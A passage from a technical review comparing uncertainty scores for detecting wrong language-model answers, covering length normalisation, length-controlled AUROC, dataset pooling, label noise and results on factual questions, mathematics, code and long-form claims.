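Researchers can check for such problems by relabeling the answers with several methods. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, did this for systems in which several language-model agents discuss a question over several rounds. Their uncertainty score, also called UMAS, averages the log-probabilities of all the agents' responses, after adjusting each for how confident the other agents were. On multiple-choice and short-answer questions, the label depends on which final answer a program extracts from a long response.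 They compared five extraction methods, including two that used language models from different families. Those two agreed on 99.5% of the right-or-wrong labels.

Extraction by simple text patterns lowered the AUROC of UMAS from 0.779 to 0.695 and that of the best competing score from 0.644 to 0.592. Both lost about a third of their margin over 0.5, roughly what the formula gives for random errors. Matching the text of the answer options instead lowered UMAS to 0.700 and its competitor to 0.618, so UMAS lost 28% of its margin and the competitor only 18%. UMAS scored highest under every method, but its lead varied between 0.08 and 0.14.

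### The dispute over length normalisation

Even with perfect labels, researchers disagree about whether an uncertainty score should depend on output length. The case for length normalisation is strongest in translation, where output length depends mainly on source length.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight translation datasets. Three automatic measures of translation quality had little or no relation to output length, but sequence probability indicated more uncertainty for longer translations. It therefore ranks good long translations too low.

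Length-normalised probability and mean token entropy had the opposite bias, giving longer outputs lower uncertainty scores in translation, news summarisation and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Suppose a typical output of n tokens has an NLL of 1 + 0.1n nats. A typical 10-token output then has an NLL of 2 nats, or 0.20 per token, and a typical 40-token output has an NLL of 5 nats, or 0.125 per token. The raw score therefore favours the short output and the normalised score favours the long one, although neither is better or worse than usual for its length.

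UNCERTAINTY-LINE replaces the division with a regression. A program collects outputs from the task, fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score u from the length n, and keeps only the difference from the line:

corrected score = u − (αn + β)

Both outputs in the example get a corrected score of 0. Fitting the line requires no labels, and the method works with any uncertainty score. But the line describes one model on one kind of task, so an operator who changes either has to fit it again.

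Vashurin and colleagues do not claim that length is always irrelevant. On GSM8K, accuracy fell as answers grew longer, probably because harder problems need more steps and each step can go wrong. In summarisation, longer outputs were slightly better, perhaps because they covered more of the article. For such tasks they fit a second line, which predicts quality from length using labelled examples, and subtract the predicted quality:

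corrected score = u − (αn + β) − (δn + γ)

A long mathematical answer therefore keeps a somewhat higher uncertainty score, because answers of that length are less often right. The formula as written subtracts a quality measure from an uncertainty score in different units, so the strength of the adjustment depends on how a program scales the two. Vashurin and colleagues tested models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on translation, summarisation and mathematics, and report that the correction improved even length-normalised scores.

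Normalising by length can make error detection worse on reasoning tasks. Li and colleagues tested two models in two multi-agent systems on five datasets. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the sequence probability of the system's final response had an AUROC of 0.621, while the length-normalised version had 0.560. Rebuilding UMAS from per-token averages lowered its AUROC from 0.745 to 0.700, and Li and colleagues kept the unnormalised version.

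*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also sums uncertainty over a response's tokens instead of averaging it. The method makes several copies of the model, each with small random changes to the attention weights, and compares their next-token probabilities. A token's total uncertainty is the entropy of the copies' averaged probabilities. Subtracting the average of the copies' individual entropies leaves the epistemic part, which is large when the copies disagree. Zhang and colleagues justify the sum with the chain rule for entropy, which also underlies the realized entropy.

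Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. With Llama 3.1 8B, the summed total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.764 for the best of the other scores and 0.554 for log-likelihood. This comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from changing the weights and how much from summing more terms in longer responses.

A padding experiment isolates the effect of length on sums and averages. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) took 24 simple questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded the answers of Gemma 4, an open-weight reasoning model with 31 billion parameters. They then put the same answer after reasoning filled with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 20,000 tokens. At every length they checked that greedy decoding would still produce that answer. The padding was irrelevant to the question, so a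 good uncertainty score should have stayed the same.

Summed NLL and TokUR both rose with the padding, since every token added a little uncertainty. Mean NLL and mean token entropy fell towards the low values of a predictable counting sequence. Therefore, neither summing nor averaging makes a score independent of length.

Unlike padding, the length of natural reasoning can be real evidence of difficulty. Braun and colleagues ran three reasoning models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small) on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, graduate-level subjects, mathematics and trivia. On every benchmark, the median wrong response was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one. A model may write more because it is trying several approaches or correcting itself. It is reasonable for a score to include this information, but a program can get the same information simply by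 counting tokens.

### Comparing answers of similar length

To measure what a score adds beyond the token count, Braun and colleagues sorted the responses for each model and benchmark into ten groups by length. They computed AUROC within each group and averaged the results, weighted by group size. The table gives averages over the three models and four benchmarks. U-Lens, their score, multiplies the mean token entropy of the reasoning by a signal from the hidden state at the end of the reasoning.

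| Score | AUROC, all responses | AUROC within length groups |
|---|---|---|
| Response length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Before controlling for length, counting tokens did better than semantic entropy, mean token entropy and length-normalised probability. Within length groups, it was barely better than guessing, probably because lengths still varied inside each group. TokUR had the highest AUROC of the existing scores before the control, but within length groups it was below mean token entropy for all three models. Much of TokUR's advantage on these benchmarks therefore came from length, although it runs the model five times per response. The original TokUR experiments used smaller models, so length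 could account for a different share of its advantage there.

Controlling for length can also raise an AUROC. For Magistral Small, the AUROC of length-normalised probability rose from 0.602 to 0.619. One explanation is that averaging makes long responses look more confident even though they are more often wrong, which lowers the AUROC when responses of all lengths are ranked together. An AUROC that rises within length groups suggests that the score's dependence on length was obscuring useful information.

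Learned selectors also need to be tested on answers of similar length. Braun and colleagues trained a linear probe on Gemma 4's hidden states for trivia questions and applied it to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Its AUROC was 0.711 overall but 0.461 within length groups, slightly worse than guessing. On new trivia questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.781 overall and 0.746 within length groups. The apparent transfer to MMLU-Pro therefore depended on answer length, while the probe's performance on trivia mostly did not.

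Li and colleagues applied a similar control to UMAS, which adds up log-probabilities within each agent's response, so response length can affect it. They divided the questions in each of the 20 combinations into four groups by length. UMAS still ranked first, but its AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.693 and its lead over the strongest competing score fell from 0.120 to 0.082. AUROC also fell for every other score except length-normalised probability.

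Adding UMAS to a logistic regression that predicted correctness from length alone raised AUROC by 0.056 on average, and the gain was statistically significant in 14 of the 20 combinations. In a stricter test, the baseline regression used sequence probability, the length of the final response and the length of the whole discussion. Adding UMAS still raised AUROC by 0.041, so it provides information beyond sequence probability and length.

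Grouping answers by length makes AUROC estimates noisier because each group is small. Each combination in Li and colleagues' test had 200 questions, which leaves 50 per group. If 40 of these answers are right and 10 are wrong, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.09. Averaging over many groups reduces the noise, but a result for one dataset can remain very uncertain. Braun and colleagues' design uses ten groups of 100, which has the same weakness when accuracy is high. Gemma 4 answered 89% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, which leaves about 11 wrong answers per group.

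Braun and colleagues excluded responses that ran out of tokens or contained no readable answer. For Qwen3.5 on the mathematics benchmark, this removed an average of 74 of the 1,000 responses. If many of these were very long failures, length would predict errors better in practice than in the test.

A report should give both the ordinary AUROC and the length-controlled one. An operator who only wants to find wrong answers needs the ordinary figure, since a score that detects errors through answer length is still useful for that. Someone deciding whether to use a score that takes a lot of compute needs the controlled figure, which measures how much the score adds beyond token count. The controlled figure also indicates how much of the score's performance would remain if the link between length and error changed, as it might after an update that makes the model write shorter answers.

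### Pooling questions from different datasets

The mix of questions can produce a high AUROC, just as answer length can. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 questions from an easy dataset, where the model is right 90% of the time, and 100 from a hard one, where it is right 30% of the time. A score that gives 1 to every answer from the easy dataset and 0 to every answer from the hard one has an AUROC of 0.81 over all 200 questions. Within each dataset its AUROC is 0.50, because all the answers tie.

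Combining the datasets gives 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, or 9,600 pairs. In 90 × 70 = 6,300 of these, the right answer comes from the easy dataset and the wrong one from the hard dataset. Another 90 × 10 + 30 × 70 = 3,000 pairs are ties, which each count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600, or 0.81, although the score cannot separate right from wrong answers within either dataset.

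Only 31% of the pairs in this example come from the same dataset. The other 69% compare answers from different datasets, so the pooled figure depends mostly on how the score ranks the datasets. Pooling can also make a score look worse than it is. If the hard dataset has one-word answers and the easy one has full sentences, sequence probability may rank the hard dataset higher. A score that only ranked the hard dataset above the easy one would have a pooled AUROC of 0.19. Even a score that worked well within both datasets could have a poor pooled figure.

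The pooled AUROC also depends on the proportion of questions from each dataset. If 180 of the 200 questions came from the easy dataset, the pooled AUROC of the original score would fall from 0.81 to 0.70, with no change in the model or the score. A pooled figure is therefore meaningful only for an application with the same proportions of questions as the test.

Calculating AUROC separately for each dataset and then averaging avoids comparing answers from different datasets, but the average can hide large differences. In Li and colleagues' results for Llama 4 Scout, sequence probability had an average AUROC of 0.627. When agents debated, its AUROC ranged from 0.480 on GSM-Hard, a set of mathematics problems with large numbers, to 0.786 on AQUA-RAT, also a mathematics dataset. The average would mislead a developer working on problems like those in GSM-Hard, where sequence probability was no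 better than guessing.

A single dataset can also mix easy and hard questions. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by grouping mathematics problems according to difficulty. They had Qwen2.5 3B attempt each problem ten times and counted the failures, then drew 500 problems for each count from 0 to 10. Llama 3.2 1B answered the problems, and TokUR scored its answers. AUROC was above 0.5 at every level, so TokUR did more than separate easy problems from hard ones. But AUROC tended to fall as difficulty increased, especially between seven and nine failures.

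AUROC rose slightly at ten failures, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the very small share of right answers at that level. With so few right answers the estimate is noisy, so the rise is weak evidence that the score works better on the hardest problems. The groups are also based on how hard Qwen found the problems, so problems within each group would still differ in difficulty for Llama.

### A checklist for a comparison

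Anyone running or judging a comparison of uncertainty scores can use the following checks:

- Have people label a random sample of answers, and compare the correctness function with them separately for short and long answers. In the example with mislabelled long answers, overall agreement was 85%, but agreement was 100% on short answers and 70% on long ones. With 450 checked answers and 95% agreement, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. With 150 it is about 3.5.
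- Include a length-only baseline. Count the same tokens that the score uses, because the length of the final answer and the length of the reasoning can have different relations to correctness.
- Give results within length groups alongside the ordinary ones. If the groups would contain too few wrong answers, use a regression to measure how much the score adds to length.
- Give results for each dataset, with its accuracy and number of questions. If an application will receive a mix of questions, calculate a separate pooled figure with the expected proportions.
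- Put a confidence interval on the difference between two scores. A program can draw questions at random with replacement, recompute both AUROCs on the drawn set and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. If the test includes several answers per question, the program should draw whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent.
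- Use a judge that plays no part in generating the answers or computing the score, ideally from a different model family. Relabel the answers with a second judge and check whether the order of the scores changes. For a selector, the judge that labels the test answers should also differ from the one that labelled the training answers.

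## Results when the scores are compared on the same answers

Few published comparisons apply all of these checks, but several test sequence probability and entropy on the same answers with the same labels. Which score predicts errors better depends on the type of output. On short factual answers, the probability of one greedy output predicts errors about as well as entropy over ten samples. On code, entropy over ten samples does much better, provided there is a way to tell which programs behave alike. The result can also depend on whether a paper tests the raw product or the length-normalised score, since papers use the same name for both.

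### Short factual answers

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal, *Nature*, 2024) covered short phrases, full sentences and longer biographies, which it split into factual claims with a question for each. Aichberger and colleagues point out that this study, like several others on entropy, left out the likelihood of a single output as a baseline. Without that baseline, a study can't show whether the extra samples improve on a score already available from the first answer.

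*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compares nearly thirty scores in one software framework on eleven tasks, which cover question answering, translation, summarisation and the checking of single claims in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. The benchmark lists the raw product of token probabilities, which it calls "maximum sequence probability", separately from perplexity, the length-normalised form. Vashurin and colleagues remark that scores computed from one output's token probabilities often do about as well as scores that need much more computation.

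Aichberger and colleagues tested that idea most directly. They used six models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each before and after training to follow instructions. The questions came from TriviaQA (more than 3,000), NQ-Open (more than 3,600 questions that people typed into Google) and SVAMP (just over 300 elementary math problems). Each model answered each question once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence.

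G-NLL used only the greedy answer, while the five entropy scores each used ten samples. These scores were predictive entropy, semantic entropy, length-normalised versions of both, and discrete semantic entropy. The researchers chose the sampling temperature for each dataset using labelled held-out questions, so the entropy scores had some help from labels that G-NLL did not have.

Short-phrase answers had two sets of correctness labels. One set marked an answer correct if its word-overlap F1 with the reference exceeded 0.5, and the other came from Llama 3.1 70B acting as judge. Full-sentence answers had only the judge's labels. Six models and these three combinations of answer type and label give 18 settings, and the result for each setting is an average over the three datasets.

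Across all 18, G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721. The best entropy score, discrete semantic entropy, had 0.707. G-NLL beat all five entropy scores in 13 settings, and its lead was statistically significant in five of those. Averaging the published results over the six models gives:

| Output and labels | G-NLL (raw) | Length-normalised version | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.826 | 0.815 | 0.807 |
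| Short phrases, judging model | 0.720 | 0.713 | 0.709 |
| Full sentences, judging model | 0.617 | 0.547 | 0.606 |

On short phrases, G-NLL's lead over discrete semantic entropy falls from 0.019 with word-overlap labels to about 0.01 with the judge's labels. Its lead over the best entropy score in each setting falls from 0.013 to 0.005. With the judge's labels, none of the six short-phrase differences was larger than about one standard error.

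The averages show little sign that word overlap favoured G-NLL through answer length. Switching from word overlap to the judge reduced the margin over 0.5 by the same share, about a third, for both G-NLL and discrete semantic entropy, as random label errors would. A weakness of the judge is that Llama 3.1 70B marked every answer, including its own and those from closely related models.

The average also hides a difference between datasets. These are the figures for short phrases with the judge's labels, again averaged over the six models:

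| Dataset | G-NLL (raw) | Discrete semantic entropy | Length-normalised semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.715 | 0.675 | 0.703 |
| SVAMP | 0.760 | 0.761 | 0.752 |
| NQ-Open | 0.683 | 0.691 | 0.672 |

G-NLL beat every entropy score for all six models on TriviaQA, but for only one model on NQ-Open, with a tie for another. The best entropy score was the length-normalised version on TriviaQA and the discrete one on the other two datasets, so choosing discrete semantic entropy for its good overall average would mean using the weaker of the two on TriviaQA. G-NLL is always close to the best score in this table, which is a better argument for it than its overall lead of 0.014.

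Length normalisation matters more than the choice between probability and entropy. Raw sequence probability beat the length-normalised version in all 18 settings, by about 0.01 on short phrases and by 0.07 on full sentences. The length-normalised version averaged 0.691 overall, so discrete semantic entropy would have won if the researchers had tested only that version of probability.

It is unclear why the raw score does so much better on sentences. The dilution that Aichberger and colleagues attribute to averaging may explain it. Wrong sentences may also be longer, in which case counting words would help identify them too. The experiment had no length-only baseline and no results within length groups, so it can't separate the two explanations. The lead on sentences also depends on the two Llama models without instruction training, since discrete semantic entropy did better for three of the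 other four models.

### What a small gap is worth

In a simple example, an AUROC gap of 0.014 amounts to about four errors per 1,000 questions. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 650 right, and that the system withholds the 200 answers with the lowest confidence scores. Suppose also that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. With an AUROC of 0.721, about 225 of the 800 answers shown are wrong, compared with about 229 at 0.707 and 280 with random withholding.

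Real scores don't follow these neat distributions, but the measured difference is also small. Aichberger and colleagues report accuracy after rejecting the 20% of answers that each score ranks as least certain. Accuracy on the remaining answers was 72.9% for G-NLL, 71.8% for discrete semantic entropy and 72.0% for length-normalised predictive entropy, the best entropy score on this measure. For every 1,000 questions, 800 answers would be shown, of which 217, 226 and 224 respectively would be wrong. These averages include another set of judge's labels, so they are not expected to match the calculation exactly.

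A user would not notice a difference of four to nine errors in 800 answers. But the entropy scores required much more computation, because they needed ten extra answers to every question, and most of these scores also needed a second model to group the answers by meaning.

### Mathematics

A worked solution to a mathematics problem can be hundreds of tokens long, so sums and averages over tokens behave very differently. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 problems each from MATH500 and GSM8K. Their decoder extends 32 partial solutions in parallel, favours the more probable ones and returns one at the end. They compared several scores from the same run, including the raw log-probability of the returned solution. This score differs slightly from G-NLL because the decoder samples at a low temperature instead of always taking the most probable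 token.

Their own scores add up Rényi entropies step by step over the 32 partial solutions. The table averages the published AUROCs over the four models:

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi entropy, order 1/2 | 0.851 | 0.740 |
| Rényi entropy, order 1 (Shannon) | 0.834 | 0.740 |
| Rényi entropy, order 4 | 0.824 | 0.717 |
| Sequence probability (raw) | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.584 | 0.734 |
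| Agreement among the 32 answers | 0.637 | 0.686 |
| Response length alone | 0.736 | 0.548 |

The order-4 Rényi score beat sequence probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 0.013. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the scores were 0.806 and 0.805. Such small differences are expected because high-order entropies closely track log-probability. The order-1/2 score led sequence probability by more, 0.022 to 0.044. In another test on MATH500, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, however, the Rényi scores reached only 0.863 to 0.867, against 0.860 for sequence probability.

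To check whether order 1/2 was just a lucky pick from many candidates, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues left out each of the eight combinations in turn and chose the order that did best on the other seven. They got 1/2 every time.

Much of the signal in these scores on MATH500 comes from response length. For Llama 3.1 8B, length alone had an AUROC of 0.852, and sequence probability had 0.862. Mean token entropy, which divides by length, had 0.390 for the same model, so answers with lower mean entropy were more often wrong. On GSM8K, length predicted errors poorly, and dividing by it did much less harm. Mean token entropy was the best score there for two of the four models, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B it reached 0.820, compared with 0.741 for sequence probability. Before choosing between a summed and an averaged score for mathematical solutions, it therefore helps to check how well length predicts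 errors on those problems.

This study controlled for response length by splitting the problems into four length groups. Within these groups, the order-1/2 score still led sequence probability by 0.020 to 0.052, so its advantage is real but moderate.

Most users don't run a decoder with 32 parallel solutions. A simpler version sums the order-1/2 entropies along only the returned solution, so it needs no extra solutions. It scored 0.013 to 0.033 higher than sequence probability in all seven combinations for which the researchers recorded it. Unlike sequence probability, it requires the probabilities of alternative tokens at each step.

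The experiment doesn't test semantic entropy or agreement among independent samples, the scores that matter most to an operator with more compute. Its agreement score comes from 32 solutions that share early steps, because the decoder copies promising partial solutions and drops others. Solutions that share steps tend to agree even when they are wrong, so agreement among independent samples could do considerably better than the 0.637 in the table.

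### Code

Labels for code are more trustworthy because they come from running tests rather than from a judging model, whose errors could coincide with the score's. Tests can still miss bugs. Besides the 1,055 Python problems, Bouchard and colleagues used 386 problems in Java and 270 in SQL, the language for querying databases. The same five Gemini and GPT models wrote one greedy program per problem and ten samples at temperature 1. A SQL query was labeled correct if it returned the same output as a reference query.

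Ordinary semantic entropy failed on this task because the entailment classifier put nearly all programs for a problem into one group, whether or not they did the same thing. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58 in all but one combination of model and language. Bouchard and colleagues therefore replaced the classifier with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. Functional entropy is the discrete entropy of the resulting groups.

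They also tested a score based on the entropy of single tokens. At each step it takes the entropy over the few most likely tokens and rescales it so that 1 means certainty and 0 means that all of them are equally likely. The lowest value in the program is the minimum token negentropy. Another score, P(True), comes from asking the model whether its own program is correct and reading off the probability of the token "True". The table averages the AUROCs over the five models:

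| Score | Outputs needed | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (apparently length-normalised) | 1 | 0.704 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
| Minimum token probability | 1 | 0.752 | 0.641 | 0.644 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 1 | 0.776 | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| P(True) | 1, plus a question | 0.798 | 0.604 | 0.719 |
| Stated confidence | 1, plus a question | 0.703 | 0.595 | 0.641 |
| Functional entropy | 11, plus comparisons | 0.851 | 0.674 | 0.756 |

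Functional entropy or one of two close variants that use the same equivalence judgements had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations. The exceptions include Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on Java, where minimum token probability was highest at 0.705, and GPT-4o on SQL, where P(True) was highest at 0.818.

Under the earlier assumptions about the scores, functional entropy's lead on Python is large enough to matter. GPT-4o solved 56% of the Python problems. If it attempted 1,000 similar problems and the system showed only the 500 programs with the highest confidence scores, about 86 of those shown would be wrong with functional entropy (AUROC 0.855), compared with about 123 with minimum token negentropy (0.768) and about 138 with length-normalised probability (0.729). On Java, functional entropy's lead over minimum token negentropy averages only 0.023, which makes generating eleven times as many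 programs hard to justify.

Among the scores that use one program, how the token values were combined mattered more than whether they were probabilities or entropies. On Python, switching from the average to the minimum added 0.048 for token probability and 0.059 for token entropy. Switching from probability to entropy added 0.013 for the averages and 0.024 for the minimums.

Functional entropy needs less extra computation than the table suggests, since results with five samples were within 0.01 to 0.02 of those with ten in most cases. The method also tolerates a fair number of grouping mistakes. When the researchers ran the programs to check the groups, more than 93% of the programs in a group behaved alike. Programs that do the same thing were wrongly split into different groups more often, which affected 10 to 18% of Python programs and perhaps as many as 45% of SQL queries. Such splits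 raise the entropy and make the model look less certain than it is, but the ranking remained reliable.

Two gaps limit what the experiment shows about sequence probability. The table omits the raw sum, which did better than the average on short answers and MATH500, and there is no length-only baseline. If harder problems need longer programs, length alone might predict failures fairly well, and the raw sum would benefit. The SQL figures are the least certain. GPT-4o-mini solved only 21% of the 270 problems, or about 57, so the 0.840 for functional entropy depends on few correct answers.

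### Long text split into claims

A single score for a whole biography is of little use, because most of its statements may be right and a few wrong. Researchers therefore split the text into short claims and score each one. Sequence probability is easy to adapt to this, by multiplying only the probabilities of the tokens that express the claim. Sampling-based scores are harder to adapt because, as Vashurin and colleagues explain, a second sampled biography may never mention the claim.

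Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, presented a method for handling doubtful claims. The model writes a text, splits it into claims and states its confidence in each. It then replaces each claim below a confidence threshold with a vaguer one that it is more sure of, so an exact birth date might become a year. They tested GPT-5.2 and four open-weight reasoning models on 183 biography requests and 76 questions from 38 subject areas.

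A fact-checking program built on gpt-oss-120b labelled the claims by searching Wikipedia for evidence. On 500 claims that people had also labelled, its precision was 0.922 and its recall 0.905. The program counts a claim as wrong if it finds no support, so it can mark a true but obscure fact as an error. gpt-oss-120b was also one of the five models tested, so it checked its own text.

Goren and colleagues compared confidence scores and found that stated confidence gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than P(True) or scores based on log-probability, and the best overall. They do not specify in the main text whether the log-probability scores were sums or averages.

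Token probabilities may do badly here for several reasons. All five models reason before they write, which can push token probabilities close to 1 even in wrong claims. The wording of a claim also affects its probability, and one sentence can hold several claims whose tokens overlap. Stated confidence avoids these problems, and the model can compare the claims in a text because it rates them all in one list. The experiment does not test these explanations, and it does not include an entropy score from samples or a baseline that uses only claim length.

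The result can't be assumed to hold for other outputs, because on code, stated confidence was among the weakest scores in the table, about level with length-normalised probability.

Whichever score is used, results also depend on how the system treats doubtful claims. Goren and colleagues compared making a claim vaguer with deleting it, using the same stated confidence for both. They measured coverage as the share of information that survives and risk as the share of unsupported claims. On biographies, making claims vaguer instead of deleting them lowered the average area under the risk–coverage curve from 0.472 to 0.385. For GPT-5.2, the area fell from 0.116 to 0.075.

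### A wider benchmark

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 scores on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of 164 Python problems). The models were Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and DeepSeek-V3, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The paper ranks the scores by their average performance on seven measures for the Qwen and Llama models.

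Deg and EigV ranked highest. Both scores sample several answers and measure how similar each pair is. Deg summarises how close each answer is to the others, and EigV is a continuous measure of how many different meanings the answers have. Raw sequence probability came next and was the best of the scores that need only one output. At first sight, this agrees well with the G-NLL experiment.

The results for single tasks are less tidy. These are AUROCs for Qwen3 1.7B:

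| Score | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (raw) | 0.676 | 0.473 | 0.561 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.710 | 0.387 | 0.638 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.694 | 0.376 | 0.552 |
| Deg | 0.699 | 0.457 | 0.546 |

On TriviaQA the length-normalised score beats the raw one by 0.034, with margins of error below 0.01. Aichberger and colleagues found the reverse on short answers with larger models. The two experiments differ in models, prompts and labels, and any of these could explain the disagreement. For instance, the small model may sometimes add words to a correct answer, which the raw score would penalise. The rule that the raw score is better for short answers therefore needs checking on the model being used.

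The GSM8K column provides almost no evidence about mathematics, because the model had no room to reason and got nearly everything wrong. The selective risk averaged about 98%, which implies that roughly one answer in fifty was right. With so few right answers, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.05. The margin is similar on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. Deg scores lower than raw sequence probability there, but the difference is well within that margin.

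There are two further reasons to be cautious about the overall ranking. Three of the seven measures concern calibration, which an operator can correct with a few hundred labels, and the scores may not all refer to the same answers. On GSM8K, the average selective risk was about 87% for stated confidence and P(True), but about 98% for raw sequence probability. P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.375 on that task, so good ranking can't explain its lower risk. More likely, the prompts for these two scores led the model to more correct answers. If so, the two scores do better on measures that depend on accuracy, such as the area under the risk–coverage curve, because the answers differ.

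### Comparisons that include a learned selector

Learned selectors are mostly absent from these experiments. None of the 16 scores that Ou and colleagues ranked is trained on answers labelled right or wrong, although their survey of methods lists the learned selector from Yaldiz and colleagues. LM-Polygraph includes scores that need training data, but most of these only measure how far an input is from that data, which can flag an unfamiliar question without any training on which answers are wrong.

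Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report one small comparison, on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained a logistic regression on four scores from the same run: the order-1/2 Rényi entropy, sequence probability, mean token entropy and agreement. They fitted it on four fifths of the 500 problems and tested it on the rest, five times over. The regression's AUROC was 0.878, compared with 0.844 for the order-1/2 entropy alone under the same procedure.

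Most of that gain does not depend on the new entropy score. Adding it to the other three scores raised the AUROC by between 0.001 and 0.023 across the eight combinations of model and dataset. For this model on MATH500, the other three together must therefore have reached at least 0.855, more than the order-1/2 entropy achieved alone. With 400 labelled problems, a simple regression on ordinary scores did better than the best single formula.

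Length may account for part of this. Like Gupta and colleagues' network, the regression had both a sum and an average among its inputs, and length can be roughly estimated from the two. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.678 for this model. The regression was also trained and tested on problems from the same dataset, which suits a learned selector best.

The trivia test by Yaldiz and colleagues is unusual in comparing all three families of scores on the same questions. Their learned selector beat semantic entropy, which beat length-normalised probability. In the G-NLL experiment, raw probability was better than the length-normalised version by only about 0.01 on short phrases, and a difference of that size would not change the order in the trivia test. It is still unknown how much raw probability would gain on Llama 2 7B, the model used in that test, or how much of the selector's lead would remain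 if sequence probability could use the same labels.

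## How model size and post-training change the scores

The models in these comparisons ranged from about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some were base models, which developers train only to predict text. Others had also gone through post-training, a later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Size and post-training can affect how well a score ranks answers, how well it is calibrated, and which score does best. Any of these can change without the others changing.

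### The effect of accuracy

A larger model usually answers more questions correctly, and this alone improves its risk–coverage figures. Suppose a score puts 80% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones in a high-confidence group, and a system shows only that group. The AUROC is 0.75 whatever the model's accuracy. If the model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, the group contains 400 right answers and 150 wrong ones, so coverage is 55% and selective risk is 27%. If it gets 800 right, the group contains 640 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so coverage rises to 70% and selective risk drops to 9%.

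In an experiment by Aichberger and colleagues on short phrases with word-overlap labels, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.824 for the base Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 0.820 for the one with 70 billion. After the 20% least certain answers were rejected, accuracy on the rest was 68.1% for the small model and 83.6% for the large one. That leaves about 255 wrong answers per 1,000 questions for the small model and 131 for the large one, and none of the improvement comes from better ranking.

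Higher accuracy can also lower the measured AUROC, because right answers mislabelled as wrong then make up a larger share of the answers labelled wrong. Suppose a correctness function marks 5% of right answers as wrong, regardless of their scores, and makes no other mistakes. At 50% accuracy on 1,000 answers, 25 of the 525 labelled wrong are really right, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.79. At 90% accuracy, 45 of the 145 labelled wrong are really right, and the same true AUROC is measured as 0.71. A modest drop in AUROC between a small model and a large one may therefore come from label errors rather than a less effective uncertainty score.

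### Ranking at different sizes

Early work suggested that uncertainty scores improve with model size. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions, and that P(True) improved with scale. Kuhn et al. (2023) tested models of up to 30 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy's lead over other scores grew with size.

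Newer results are less consistent. For the base versions of Llama 3.1, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters changed G-NLL's average AUROC by no more than 0.004 on short phrases or full sentences. For the instruction-tuned versions, the same increase in size lowered the AUROC by 0.046 on short phrases with word-overlap labels, by 0.023 with the judge's labels and by 0.053 on full sentences. The 0.023 drop is within sampling error, but the other two are about three standard errors or more.

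Results from two model sizes are enough to refute the claim that ranking always improves with scale, but not to establish a trend. The published standard errors reflect variation from the choice of questions, not how much the result would vary if Meta trained another model of the same size. The experiment's only other model, Falcon Mamba 7B, has a different architecture, so it cannot be used as a third size in the comparison.

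Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on three sets of factual questions. The models answered by greedy decoding, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Semantic entropy used five extra samples at a temperature of 0.5. These are the AUROCs:

| Dataset | Score | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
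|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sequence probability | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.748 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| | P(True) | 0.680 | 0.727 | 0.725 |
| TriviaQA | Sequence probability | 0.864 | 0.891 | 0.882 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.832 | 0.844 | 0.832 |
| | P(True) | 0.739 | 0.832 | 0.869 |
| WebQuestions | Sequence probability | 0.731 | 0.747 | 0.718 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.728 | 0.724 | 0.720 |
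| | P(True) | 0.625 | 0.715 | 0.707 |

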